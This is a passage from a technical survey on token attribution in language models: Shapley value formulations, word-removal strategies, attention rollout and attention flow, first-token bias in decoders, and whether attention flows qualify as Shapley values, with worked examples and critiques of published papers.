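They illustrate each with an experiment. For the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. This reduced the predicted risk of default much more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the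 40 genes because it also credited correlated genes that the model had left out.

The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks. Setting a feature to its average is itself an intervention on the model's input, so the test measures almost exactly what interventional values compute. The model was also a logistic regression, in which each feature has the same effect on the log odds everywhere. Unlike a language model, it can't behave strangely on off-distribution inputs, so the test couldn't reveal the main weakness of the interventional rule.

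Still, the distinction is useful. Chen and colleagues add that being true to the model is best for most explanations of AI systems, since they usually aim to explain the model. The question of which token produced an output is also about the model.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Their example against the interventional rule is a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Removing the third alone almost always gives the model a combination of inputs that can't exist.

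Their main objection to the conditional rule is that the scores depend on which features count as players, even when the model doesn't change. If we add a third coin that always matches the other two in the coin example, the model still uses only coin 1. Whichever coin arrives first gets the whole 0.5, so each coin's score is 1/6, or about 0.17. Coin 1's score has dropped from 0.25 because of an input the model ignores. In a prompt, a word's conditional score would likewise shrink as more surrounding words helped predict it.

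### Attempts at a compromise

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, intervene on the inputs but discard the combinations that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$, typically an estimate of where real data lie:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\right]$$

This means the scores don't depend on what the model does outside the region. But an input the model never reads can still get credit. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every pair of coin values that ever occurs, coin 2 gets zero as long as the coins sometimes disagree, but 0.25 if they never do. For text, the method would also need a classifier to identify natural word sequences.

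*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) keeps the conditional value and splits it into two parts. The first measures the effect of setting the feature with its links to the unknown features broken, and the second measures what the feature's value reveals about those unknown features. At $p = 1$, both coins score 0.25, but coin 1's score comes entirely from the first part and coin 2's entirely from the second, which makes it easy to see that the model doesn't read coin 2.

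Michiels and colleagues motivate this with a model that reads only the first of its two inputs, used in two settings. In a court, the inputs are a previous offence and race, and the explanation should show that race played no part. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and the patient may benefit from hearing about obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate. The hospital argument holds only if obesity raises the heart rate. If the two were only correlated, the score would be the same, but the advice might be bad. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations would be more intuitive, but point out that these are often unknown.

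*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) avoids the split by finding groups of features that interact, in the model or in the data, and giving each group one score. Under the conditional rule, correlated coins form a single group with a score of 0.5. A shared score is appropriate when the members of a group can't be told apart. In a transformer, however, almost every token interacts with every other to some degree, so the group could be the whole prompt unless the method ignores weak interactions.

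### Four ways to remove a word

Text offers an option that tables don't. A model that expects ten columns can't run on nine, but a language model accepts a shorter prompt. Here are the four usual ways of removing "key":

| Method | What the model reads | Closest value function | Later positions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the to the cabinets | Neither: one fixed alternative | Move up by one | Often breaks |
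| Mask token | the ___ to the cabinets | Neither: one fixed alternative | Stay | Depends on the model's training |
| Unrelated word | the Tuesday to the cabinets | Interventional, after averaging over many words | Stay, if the token count is the same | Usually breaks |
| Infill by a language model | the door to the cabinets | Conditional, after averaging over many infills | Stay, if the token count is the same | Usually survives |

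Deleting a token is easy, but it moves every later token up one position and so changes their position vectors. The effect on the sentence also varies by word. Removing "very" may leave a good sentence, while removing "to" leaves a broken phrase. Removing "not" is informative because it leaves a good sentence with the opposite meaning. The three scores therefore measure different things, although they appear in the same chart.

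*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens without replacing them. It joins the remaining tokens, sends them to the model, and compares the response with the response to the full prompt. The value function is the cosine similarity of the two responses' TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give more weight to rare ones. A token therefore scores highly if its absence changes the wording of the response, even if the substance stays the same. The method needs no access to the model's internals or probabilities, so it works on commercial models available only through an API.

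Despite the name, its estimate isn't quite a Shapley value. For each token, the method takes the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain the token and subtracts the average over those that don't. With all subsets in the sample, this gives every set of companions the same weight. That is the Banzhaf value, a different way of sharing credit, whereas the Shapley value gives the same weight to every order of arrival. With the smallest sample, the method uses only the prompts that lack a single token, and the score becomes

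$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out scores do, so a twice-stated fact would again get almost no credit.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts and checking that these scored lower than the original words. The gap was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores don't depend on the words, so their gap suggests that about half of the method's margin could be noise or an artefact of the test. The test also favours deletion, because deleting an inserted word repairs the prompt while deleting an original word damages it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect broken sentences rather than the words' importance.

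Replacing a token with a mask keeps every other word in place. Occlusion, an older method, masks or replaces each token in turn and records the change in output. BERT was trained to fill in masked tokens, but a decoder trained only to continue text has no such training, so for it the mask is another off-distribution input. In either case, the result is relative to one fixed replacement, and a different replacement can change how credit is divided. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), each input gets half of the credit, but measured from (1, 0), the second input gets all of it.

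A mask can also stand for the conditional value if a model has learned to treat it that way. Frye and colleagues propose two ways to estimate conditional values. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features. The other trains a separate model on masked inputs to predict the original model's average output directly. Taufiq and colleagues object that training this separate model is harder than training the original.

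Replacing a removed token with unrelated words comes closest to the interventional rule. One draws a replacement word according to its overall frequency and repeats this many times. To remove several words together, one replaces them with the words at the same positions in another text. A single unrelated word such as "Tuesday" is only one draw, and its own meaning may affect the output.

The damage also depends on how many tokens are missing at once. A leave-one-out score changes only one position, but a Shapley value averages a token's effect over cases where any number of the other tokens is equally likely to be present. For a 20-token prompt, half the weight in that average therefore falls on cases with nine or fewer of the other 19 tokens in place. Deleting the missing tokens leaves disconnected words, while infilling them produces fluent text that may be about something else. Scoring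 whole sentences instead of tokens reduces the problem but gives less detail.

### When the neighbours give the word away

Infill looks like the best of the four, since it keeps both the positions and the grammar. But it may put the original word back, a problem that is especially severe in text, where neighbouring words often predict the missing one.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $b$ be the probability that the infill returns the original word. Under the conditional rule, the leave-one-out score is

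$$v(N) - v_{\text{cond}}(N \setminus \{i\}) = (1 - b)\,\left(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average output when a different word fills the gap. The score is thus the effect of changing the word multiplied by the chance that the context allows a change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for "the ___ to the cabinets" the infill is "key" 60% of the time and "keys" 40% of the time, and that the probability of a singular verb is 0.8 with "key" and 0.1 with "keys". The score of "key" is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Now suppose a sentence about a single key comes first, so that the infill is "key" 98% of the time and "keys" 2% of the time, and the model reacts to the two words as before. The score drops to 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, even though replacing "key" with "keys" would still lower the probability of a singular verb by 0.7.

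The coins behave the same way. Under the conditional rule, coin 1's leave-one-out score is $1 - p$, which is zero when the coins always agree, even though coin 1 is the only input the model reads. Coin 2 also scores zero. Conditional leave-one-out scores never credit an unread input, but they can fail to credit one that the model relies on. Conditional Shapley values instead share the credit between the two coins. A conditional method therefore either loses the credit for a predictable word in a prompt or spreads it over the neighbouring words.

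Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, have carried out the conditional version in full for single tokens. They keep the position and average over every token in the vocabulary. For a prompt $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a response $r$, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid t_1, \dots, t_i, \dots, t_n)}{\sum_{t'} B(t')\, P(r \mid t_1, \dots, t', \dots, t_n)}$$

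where $B(t')$ is the probability of token $t'$ in that position given the words on both sides. A decoder predicts only from left to right, so they obtain $B$ from Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $t'$ after the words to its left by the probability of the words to its right once $t'$ is in place, and rescale the products to sum to 1. The model under study therefore serves as its own infill model, which avoids bringing in a second one.

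The formula sets a ceiling on the scores. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $B(t_i)$ times the numerator, and hence

$$A_i \le \log \frac{1}{B(t_i)}$$

If the context makes a token 90% certain, the method can credit it with raising the response's probability by at most a factor of 1.11, however strongly the model reacts to it.

A score near zero can therefore mean that the context makes the word predictable or that the word doesn't matter. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish these cases by also reporting the entropy of $B$, which measures how freely the word could vary. In most of their eight models, tokens with scores near zero had low entropy, so they were mostly words that the context made predictable. In the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many had high entropy, so they were words that the context didn't predict and that made little difference to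 the response. One prompt began "The police officer walked into the room". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave "customs" and "security" higher probabilities than "police", and the score of "police" was near zero, presumably because the action that followed, inspecting a doorknob, was plausible for all three kinds of officer.

Infill doesn't guarantee real words, either. The same model splits "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and in one prompt "age" got a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made the response more likely. The model ranked "entence" highest as a replacement. Substituting it produced "Passentence", and the model answered the altered prompt more coherently than the original.

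The method needs a run for every vocabulary entry at every position, which comes to 640,000 runs for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest that summing over only the most likely tokens would reduce the number of runs.

To learn how the model uses a word, it makes more sense to replace the word with plausible alternatives and leave the original out of the average. This gives the effect of a change without the factor $1 - b$, on text that is still reasonably natural. Similarly, ReAgent, one of the methods that Shilpika and colleagues compare with their own, swaps in plausible alternatives and measures how much the output changes. The result depends on the list of alternatives. For example, replacing "key" with "keys" tests whether the model tracks singular and plural,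 which replacing it with "door" barely does.

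## Can attention be traced back to the input tokens?

Tracing requires only the model's run on the original text. Attention weights are the obvious quantities to trace because the model already computes them and they look like scores, since they are positive and sum to 1.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers were already reading attention weights as explanations in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, carry information forward, and often have an attention layer on top that averages the hidden states. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. They found these alternatives by shuffling the model's attention weights or searching for the most different set that barely changed the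 output.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. In a model that attends over the sentences of a document, setting the highest weight to zero left the decision unchanged for more than 84% of documents in each of four data sets. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. But they also ranked items by gradient or by attention weight and removed them in that order until the decision changed. In every model that mixed context before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

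In models that did not mix context before the attention layer, it took far fewer removals to change the decision, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention weights were a better guide when each vector still represented a single word. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent network spreads the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states, so removing any one state has little effect.

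Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but objected to the argument from alternative attention weights, because the actual weights could be meaningful even if others give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had also changed the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This partly worked. On film reviews, one such model classified as well as the original with considerably different attention weights.

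They then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that looks at words without context. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on film reviews was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation has to be plausible or faithful. We need a faithful explanation to find out which token produced an output, and they too advise caution about using attention for that.

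### Rollout and flow

In a transformer, even a faithful attention weight would not be a score for a word, because from the second layer on it applies to a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of following the weights down to the input. Both start by averaging the attention weights of all heads in layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. They then account for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each position keeping what it had, and halving the sum so that each row again adds up to 1:

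$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for the final hidden state at position $i$. The method treats each entry of $A_l$ as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. Multiplying the proportions along a route from the final hidden state to a token gives that route's share, and the matrix product sums the shares of all routes.

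Attention flow treats the same entries as pipe capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the final hidden state, with no pipe exceeding its capacity and nothing leaking at the junctions. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the minimum entry along a route, whereas rollout multiplies the entries.

Suppose that a two-layer decoder reads only two tokens, "key" and "cabinets". In both layers, the position of "cabinets" gives a weight of 0.6 to "key" and 0.4 to itself. The position of "key" can attend only to itself. Then

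$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.51 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of $R$ holds the scores for the final hidden state at "cabinets", from which the model predicts the verb. Three routes lead down from there:

| Route | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Rollout (product) | Flow (minimum) |
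|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "key", crossing over in layer 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| To "key", crossing over in layer 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| To "cabinets" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

Rollout gives "key" 0.51 and "cabinets" 0.49, while flow gives them 0.6 and 0.7. The two methods use the same attention weights but disagree about which word matters more. The flow scores don't sum to 1 because the method computes the maximum flow for each token separately.

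With only two layers, different routes to a token never share a pipe, so we can add up what they carry. In deeper networks, routes can share pipes, so the sum can exceed the actual flow. With four such layers, "key" has four routes that could each carry 0.3, for a total of 1.2. But the pipes leaving the final hidden state have a total capacity of 1, so the flow is 1. In general, finding the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

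Computing flow is slow. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow. (The rollout figure fits the scores for a single position, since multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer.) With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, $dn^2$ is 32 million and $d^2n^4$ is about $10^{15}$. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends flow to decoders and suggests merging layers or grouping tokens to save time. It also disputes Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument that flow scores are Shapley values.

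### The experiments

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, the task from which "the key to the cabinets" comes. It had six layers with eight heads each, no causal mask, and an accuracy of 96%. They added a special token to each sentence, and the model made its prediction from the final hidden state there. For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the tokens by their attention scores for that special position. They compared this with a ranking by blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The average rank correlations were:

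| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By the last layer, rollout and flow correlate with blank-out far more strongly than raw attention does. The pattern is similar but weaker for input gradients, with layer 6 correlations of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

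However, raw attention in layer 1 did almost as well as either method did in layer 6. The attention weights in layer 1 still refer to individual tokens because no mixing has happened yet. Chaining the layers thus repairs most of the damage that mixing does to attention scores, but on this task it adds very little to the raw scores from layer 1.

The results were also much worse on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which Abnar and Zuidema used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For 100 examples, the final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are close to zero, and with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across examples, they are hardly distinguishable from one another. The good result on verbs may therefore be largely due to a small model and a task in which one noun determines the answer.

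Even a method that correlated perfectly with blank-out would only reproduce a leave-one-out ranking, including its tendency to miss redundant words. Rollout's advantage is that it needs one run in total, whereas blank-out needs one per token.

### What the attention matrices leave out

Abnar and Zuidema say openly that using only attention weights involves many simplifying assumptions.

The most serious omission is the value vectors. An attention weight sets how much of a value vector enters the average, but that vector may be long, short or irrelevant to the prediction. If the product $W_V W_O$ were zero in every head, attention would move nothing between tokens, and the final hidden state at "cabinets" would depend only on "cabinets". Rollout would still give "key" 51% of the credit in the two-token example. Later methods include the value vectors for this reason.

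Rollout and flow also leave out the feed-forward network. This network can amplify one part of a mixture and suppress another, but both methods are computed as if it left the proportions unchanged. The Value Zeroing experiments showed that a score that omits this step can be badly misleading.

Averaging the heads can hide the one that matters. If one of eight heads gives all its attention to "key" and the other seven give theirs to "the", the average weight on "key" is only 1/8, even if the verb depends entirely on that one head. Metzger and colleagues instead trace each head separately. But they warn that every head reads hidden states to which all heads in the previous layer have contributed, and that heads with the same number in adjacent layers may do quite different things.

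The scores also have no sign. Attention weights are never negative, so rollout and flow can't give "cabinets" a negative score, as the Shapley calculation did. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, about an "article" on large "systems", both methods gave high scores to both nouns. That is reasonable if the scores measure how much the model uses each word, but they don't show that the two nouns have opposite effects on the prediction.

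The scores also aren't specific to any particular output. The attention matrices are the same whether we ask why the model gave a high probability to "is" or why it gave a low one to "are". Two models with identical attention weights but different output matrices could make opposite predictions and still get the same explanation.

### Why the first token gets the credit

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that attention rollout and attention flow would both favour the earliest tokens in a decoder. The effect is drastic for rollout.

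Take two tokens again, but let the second position attend equally to both. Its row of $W$ is (0.5, 0.5), so its row of $A$ is (0.25, 0.75). The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). In every layer, the second token keeps three quarters of its remaining share and loses a quarter to the first token, which never gives anything back. After $L$ layers, the second token's share of its own final hidden state is

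$$R_{22} = 0.75^L$$

This is about 0.18 after 6 layers and 0.0001 after 32.

The same happens with longer inputs. A token's rollout score is the probability that a random walk ends at that token if it starts at the final hidden state and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next position with the probabilities in $A$. Under a causal mask, the walk can only stay where it is or move to an earlier position, so it stays at the first position once it gets there. For the five words of "the key to the cabinets", with uniform attention in every layer, the first "the" gets 62% of the credit after 6 layers and 99.96% after 32. The other four words share the remaining 0.04%, including "key", which determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

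Uniform attention is not necessary for this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version for attention without residual connections. If the query and key matrices are bounded and the value matrices don't blow up, the share of any token $j > 1$ after $t$ layers is at most

$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon)^t$$

for some constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The reason is that a softmax never gives exactly zero weight to a position, so some credit moves to the first token in every layer. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

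Position schemes that favour nearby tokens work against the drift. One of them, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that after $t$ layers, the most credit goes to a token roughly $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.5$, that is about 9 positions after 6 layers and 49 after 32, so the peak still moves towards the beginning with depth.

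*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, so it can affect every hidden state. Decoders also tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it means, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. An attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't show that its content matters to the prediction.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared rollout with measured influence in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the probability of the predicted token responds to small changes in each input embedding, averaged this over many texts, and checked the results by blanking out tokens. The measured profiles were typically U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle, and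 did not collapse onto the first token.

They expressed the error of each rollout as the average distance that credit would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, the error was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 with Abnar and Zuidema's fixed half, so the usual correction for residual connections hardly helps.

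### Attempts to correct the bias

Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the fixed half with a share measured in each layer. Their matrix is $(1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l W_l$, where $\lambda_l$ is small if attention adds little to the existing hidden states. They calculate $\lambda_l$ with a two-player Shapley value, which divides the length of the layer's output between the existing hidden states and the attention update. Replacing the fixed half reduced the average error from 0.60 to 0.09.

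A smaller $\lambda$ makes a large difference because the losses compound. In the example with two tokens and uniform attention, if $\lambda$ were 0.1, the second token would keep $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of the credit for its own final hidden state after 32 layers, instead of 0.01%. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that any fixed positive $\lambda$ leads to collapse in an infinitely deep network. Later tokens keep some credit only if the values of $\lambda$ shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

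Herasimchyk and colleagues used the corrected method to predict the average influence of each position over many texts, so the 0.09 does not show that the method can find the important word in a prompt. For the models that use ALiBi, they removed everything that depends on the words from the attention scores, so the method predicts much the same profile whatever the prompt contains. For the other models, they included the value and output matrices, which ordinary rollout ignores. They identified the fixed half as a major source of the bias, but their result does not show how well the measured share would explain individual predictions.

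Another option is to adjust the scores afterwards. Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising by how many positions each token can reach. One could, for instance, divide each token's score by the score it would get under uniform attention. But for "cabinets" in the five-word example, the divisor would be $0.6^{32}$, or about 0.00000008, which would greatly magnify any small error in the attention weights.

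Flow needs less correction than rollout because its scores don't shrink with every layer. With two tokens and uniform attention, the second token's score for its own position stays at 0.75 however deep the network is. The first token's score rises by 0.25 per layer until it reaches 1, so it is still the higher of the two from the fourth layer on. Metzger and colleagues rescale the scores so that every token would get the same flow if all attention weights were equal. A real decoder's weights can't all be equal, because the first position can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, while the hundredth position's weights must sum to 1 across a hundred positions.

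### Rollout in recent comparisons

Rollout remains a common baseline. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tested it on text classifiers from BERT to Llama-2 and reports better results for its own method. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer decoder on which one would expect rollout to fail completely, given the calculation above. The test masks tokens according to their rank and subtracts a disruption score (lower is better) from a recovery score (higher is better). For rollout, the difference was only 2.46 on factual prompts and 7.14 on film reviews, but 28.85 on reading comprehension. The paper's own method scored highest on all three.

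In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images and text as input, rollout scored in the middle of the methods tested. One test adds parts of the input back in order of their scores, and a better ranking gives a higher result. On questions the model had answered correctly, rollout reached 0.541, compared with 0.499 for ReAGent, which swaps in plausible alternatives, and 0.603 for the paper's own method. Rollout may do moderately well because such tests depend largely on the order of the scores. If the first token receives 99.96% of the credit, this affects only one place in the ranking, and the order of the remaining tokens may still be informative.

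Image classifiers without a causal mask should suit rollout better. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained several classifiers to recognise defects on silicon wafers. They then removed pixels in order of importance and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so lower scores are better. A small vision transformer explained with rollout scored 0.211, while three other classifiers explained with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

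But RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures the change in output, scored about 0.1 on all of them. The test favours RISE, since both remove pixels and measure the effect. Its results also depend on what replaces the pixels. When Jia and colleagues replaced them with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, the order of the classifiers reversed, and the transformer with rollout no longer ranked first.

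## Are attention flows Shapley values?

Attention flow takes only one run of the model on unaltered text, but so far the only reason to treat its scores as credit is an analogy with water in pipes. Shapley values rest on explicit conditions, but computing them takes many runs on altered text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention flows are Shapley values as long as all the players belong to one layer, and that attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases. If they are right, attention flow would have the guarantees of Shapley values without requiring runs on altered text.

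### One flow for the whole network

A score is a Shapley value only relative to a game, which consists of a set of players and a value function $v(S)$. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore ask whether each kind of score gives the Shapley values of some game.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue by contradiction that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(N)$, so they take the payoff to be the sum of all attention weights and a player's score to be the total attention it receives. Removing a player that attends to others lowers the payoff by 1, whoever else is present, because its own weights sum to 1. Its Shapley value must therefore be 1, so all attending players would have to receive the same amount of attention, which defeats the purpose of attention. Input embeddings attend to nothing. If one is removed, the attention it received moves to the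 remaining players and the payoff stays the same, so its Shapley value would be 0 even though it receives attention. They add that a trivial extension of this argument shows that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values either.

To rule out leave-one-out scores as Shapley values, they split the Shapley formula into the orders where a player arrives last and all the other orders. The player arrives last in $1/n$ of the orders, and its contribution there is its leave-one-out score. They conclude that the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score must differ whenever the player also contributes something in the other orders.

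For flow, the players are the nodes of one layer, such as the input tokens. Let $f_i$ be the amount that leaves node $i$ in a maximum flow through the attention network. The payoff of a set of players is the flow that passes through them:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i$$

Adding player $i$ raises this payoff by $f_i$ in every order of arrival, so its average contribution over all orders is also $f_i$. The players must all come from the same layer because the same flow passes through each layer in turn, and counting it in two layers would make the scores add up to more than the total.

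The whole proof depends on Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that blocking a player reduces the payoff by exactly that player's outflow, "since the attention flow is only calculated once", on the entire graph. This makes the payoff a sum of the players' outflows by construction. A token's contribution therefore can't depend on which other tokens are present, so averaging over orders, which distinguishes a Shapley value from simpler scores, has no effect.

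### Any list of numbers will do

The same construction works for any scores, including attention weights and random numbers. If we give each player $i$ an arbitrary number $c_i$ and define $v(S)$ as the sum of the numbers for the players in $S$, then the Shapley value of player $i$ is $c_i$.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) came across this in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*. In one of their games, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of the tokens' attention-based scores. They note that the Shapley values are then a scaled version of the original scores. (The scale factor should be 1, because the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1.) Yet they repeat the claim that attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values.

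Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that attention flows are Shapley values but attention weights generally are not. They reach different conclusions because they assume that the remaining weights readjust when a player leaves the game about attention weights, but that everything else stays fixed when a player leaves the game about flow.

Their result on leave-one-out scores conflicts with their own flow game. In that game, removing token $i$ from the full set lowers the set's value by $f_i$, so every token's leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. The proof omits the case where a player contributes the same amount whether or not it arrives last, as happens in any game without interactions. The practical conclusion still holds, because the tokens' effects on a language model's output do interact, as those of "key" and "cabinets" did in the first worked example.

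Rollout scores are themselves a maximum flow. Rollout passes one unit of credit down the network in the proportions given by $A$, so no hidden state receives more than one unit and no pipe carries more than its capacity. The pipes at the final hidden state have a combined capacity of 1, so no flow can exceed rollout's total of 1. The proof that flows are Shapley values therefore also applies to rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude them.

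### Two tokens and one narrow pipe

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe $v(S)$ as the value of the flow when only the players in $S$ may carry it. This can be read naturally as blocking the other players and recomputing the maximum flow. Metzger and colleagues show that the theorem fails under this reading, because tokens with no direct connection can still compete for capacity further along.

In their example, tokens 1 and 2 can each send 0.5 to a third node, which can pass on only 0.5. The recomputed flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both. Whichever token is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25.

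A single maximum flow on the full network may give a different result. It can send 0.5 through token 1 and nothing through token 2, or the reverse, or any split in between. Metzger and colleagues suspect that this violates the symmetry condition. Whether it does depends on the game. If the payoffs come from a flow that sends nothing through token 2, token 2 contributes nothing to them, and the condition holds. But the two tokens are interchangeable in the network, so which one gets the credit depends only on which maximum flow the algorithm happens to find.

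Abnar and Zuidema's original method avoids this by computing a separate maximum flow for each token. Each token then scores 0.5, but the scores sum to 1, which is twice what the third node can pass on.

The two-layer network with "key" and "cabinets" has the same problem. Its separate flows were 0.6 and 0.7, but the pipes at the final hidden state can carry only 1 in total. Both tokens can send flow through the layer 1 hidden state at "cabinets", which can pass on 0.7. If we recompute the flow for every set of tokens, the Shapley values are

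$$\phi_{\text{key}} = \tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.7) = 0.45, \qquad \phi_{\text{cabinets}} = \tfrac12(0.7) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.55$$

The other ways of computing flow give different answers for the same attention weights:

| Method | "key" | "cabinets" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flow for each token | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| One maximum flow, as much as possible from "key" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
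| One maximum flow, as much as possible from "cabinets" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| One maximum flow, split as in rollout | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Shapley values, flow recomputed for every set | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

Even the ranking of the two words depends on which maximum flow the algorithm happens to find.

Metzger and colleagues repair the theorem by returning to separate flows and defining the payoff of a set as their sum. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value. This correspondence is trivial, as they acknowledge, because it would hold for any list of numbers. The repair restores equal treatment of interchangeable tokens, but the total payoff is now 1.3 in a network that can carry only 1. They support the method with examples instead. For instance, when GPT-2 predicted "doctor" while continuing "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted heavily towards "profession".

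### Generalized Attention Flow

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) raise the related objection that a network can have many maximum flows. They built the attention network in two equivalent ways, one with all the edges reversed, and gave both to the same solver. For every sentence they tried, the total flow was the same but the flows through individual tokens differed.

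They conclude that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's scores cannot be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. This isn't quite right, since Shapley values are unique only for a given game, and each maximum flow defines its own game. They also object that the method is not well defined, which is a better criticism.

Their remedy is to add a penalty, called a log barrier, that makes the solution unique. With $f_e$ for the flow through pipe $e$ and $u_e$ for its capacity, they in effect maximise

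$$|f| + \mu \sum_e \left[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\right]$$

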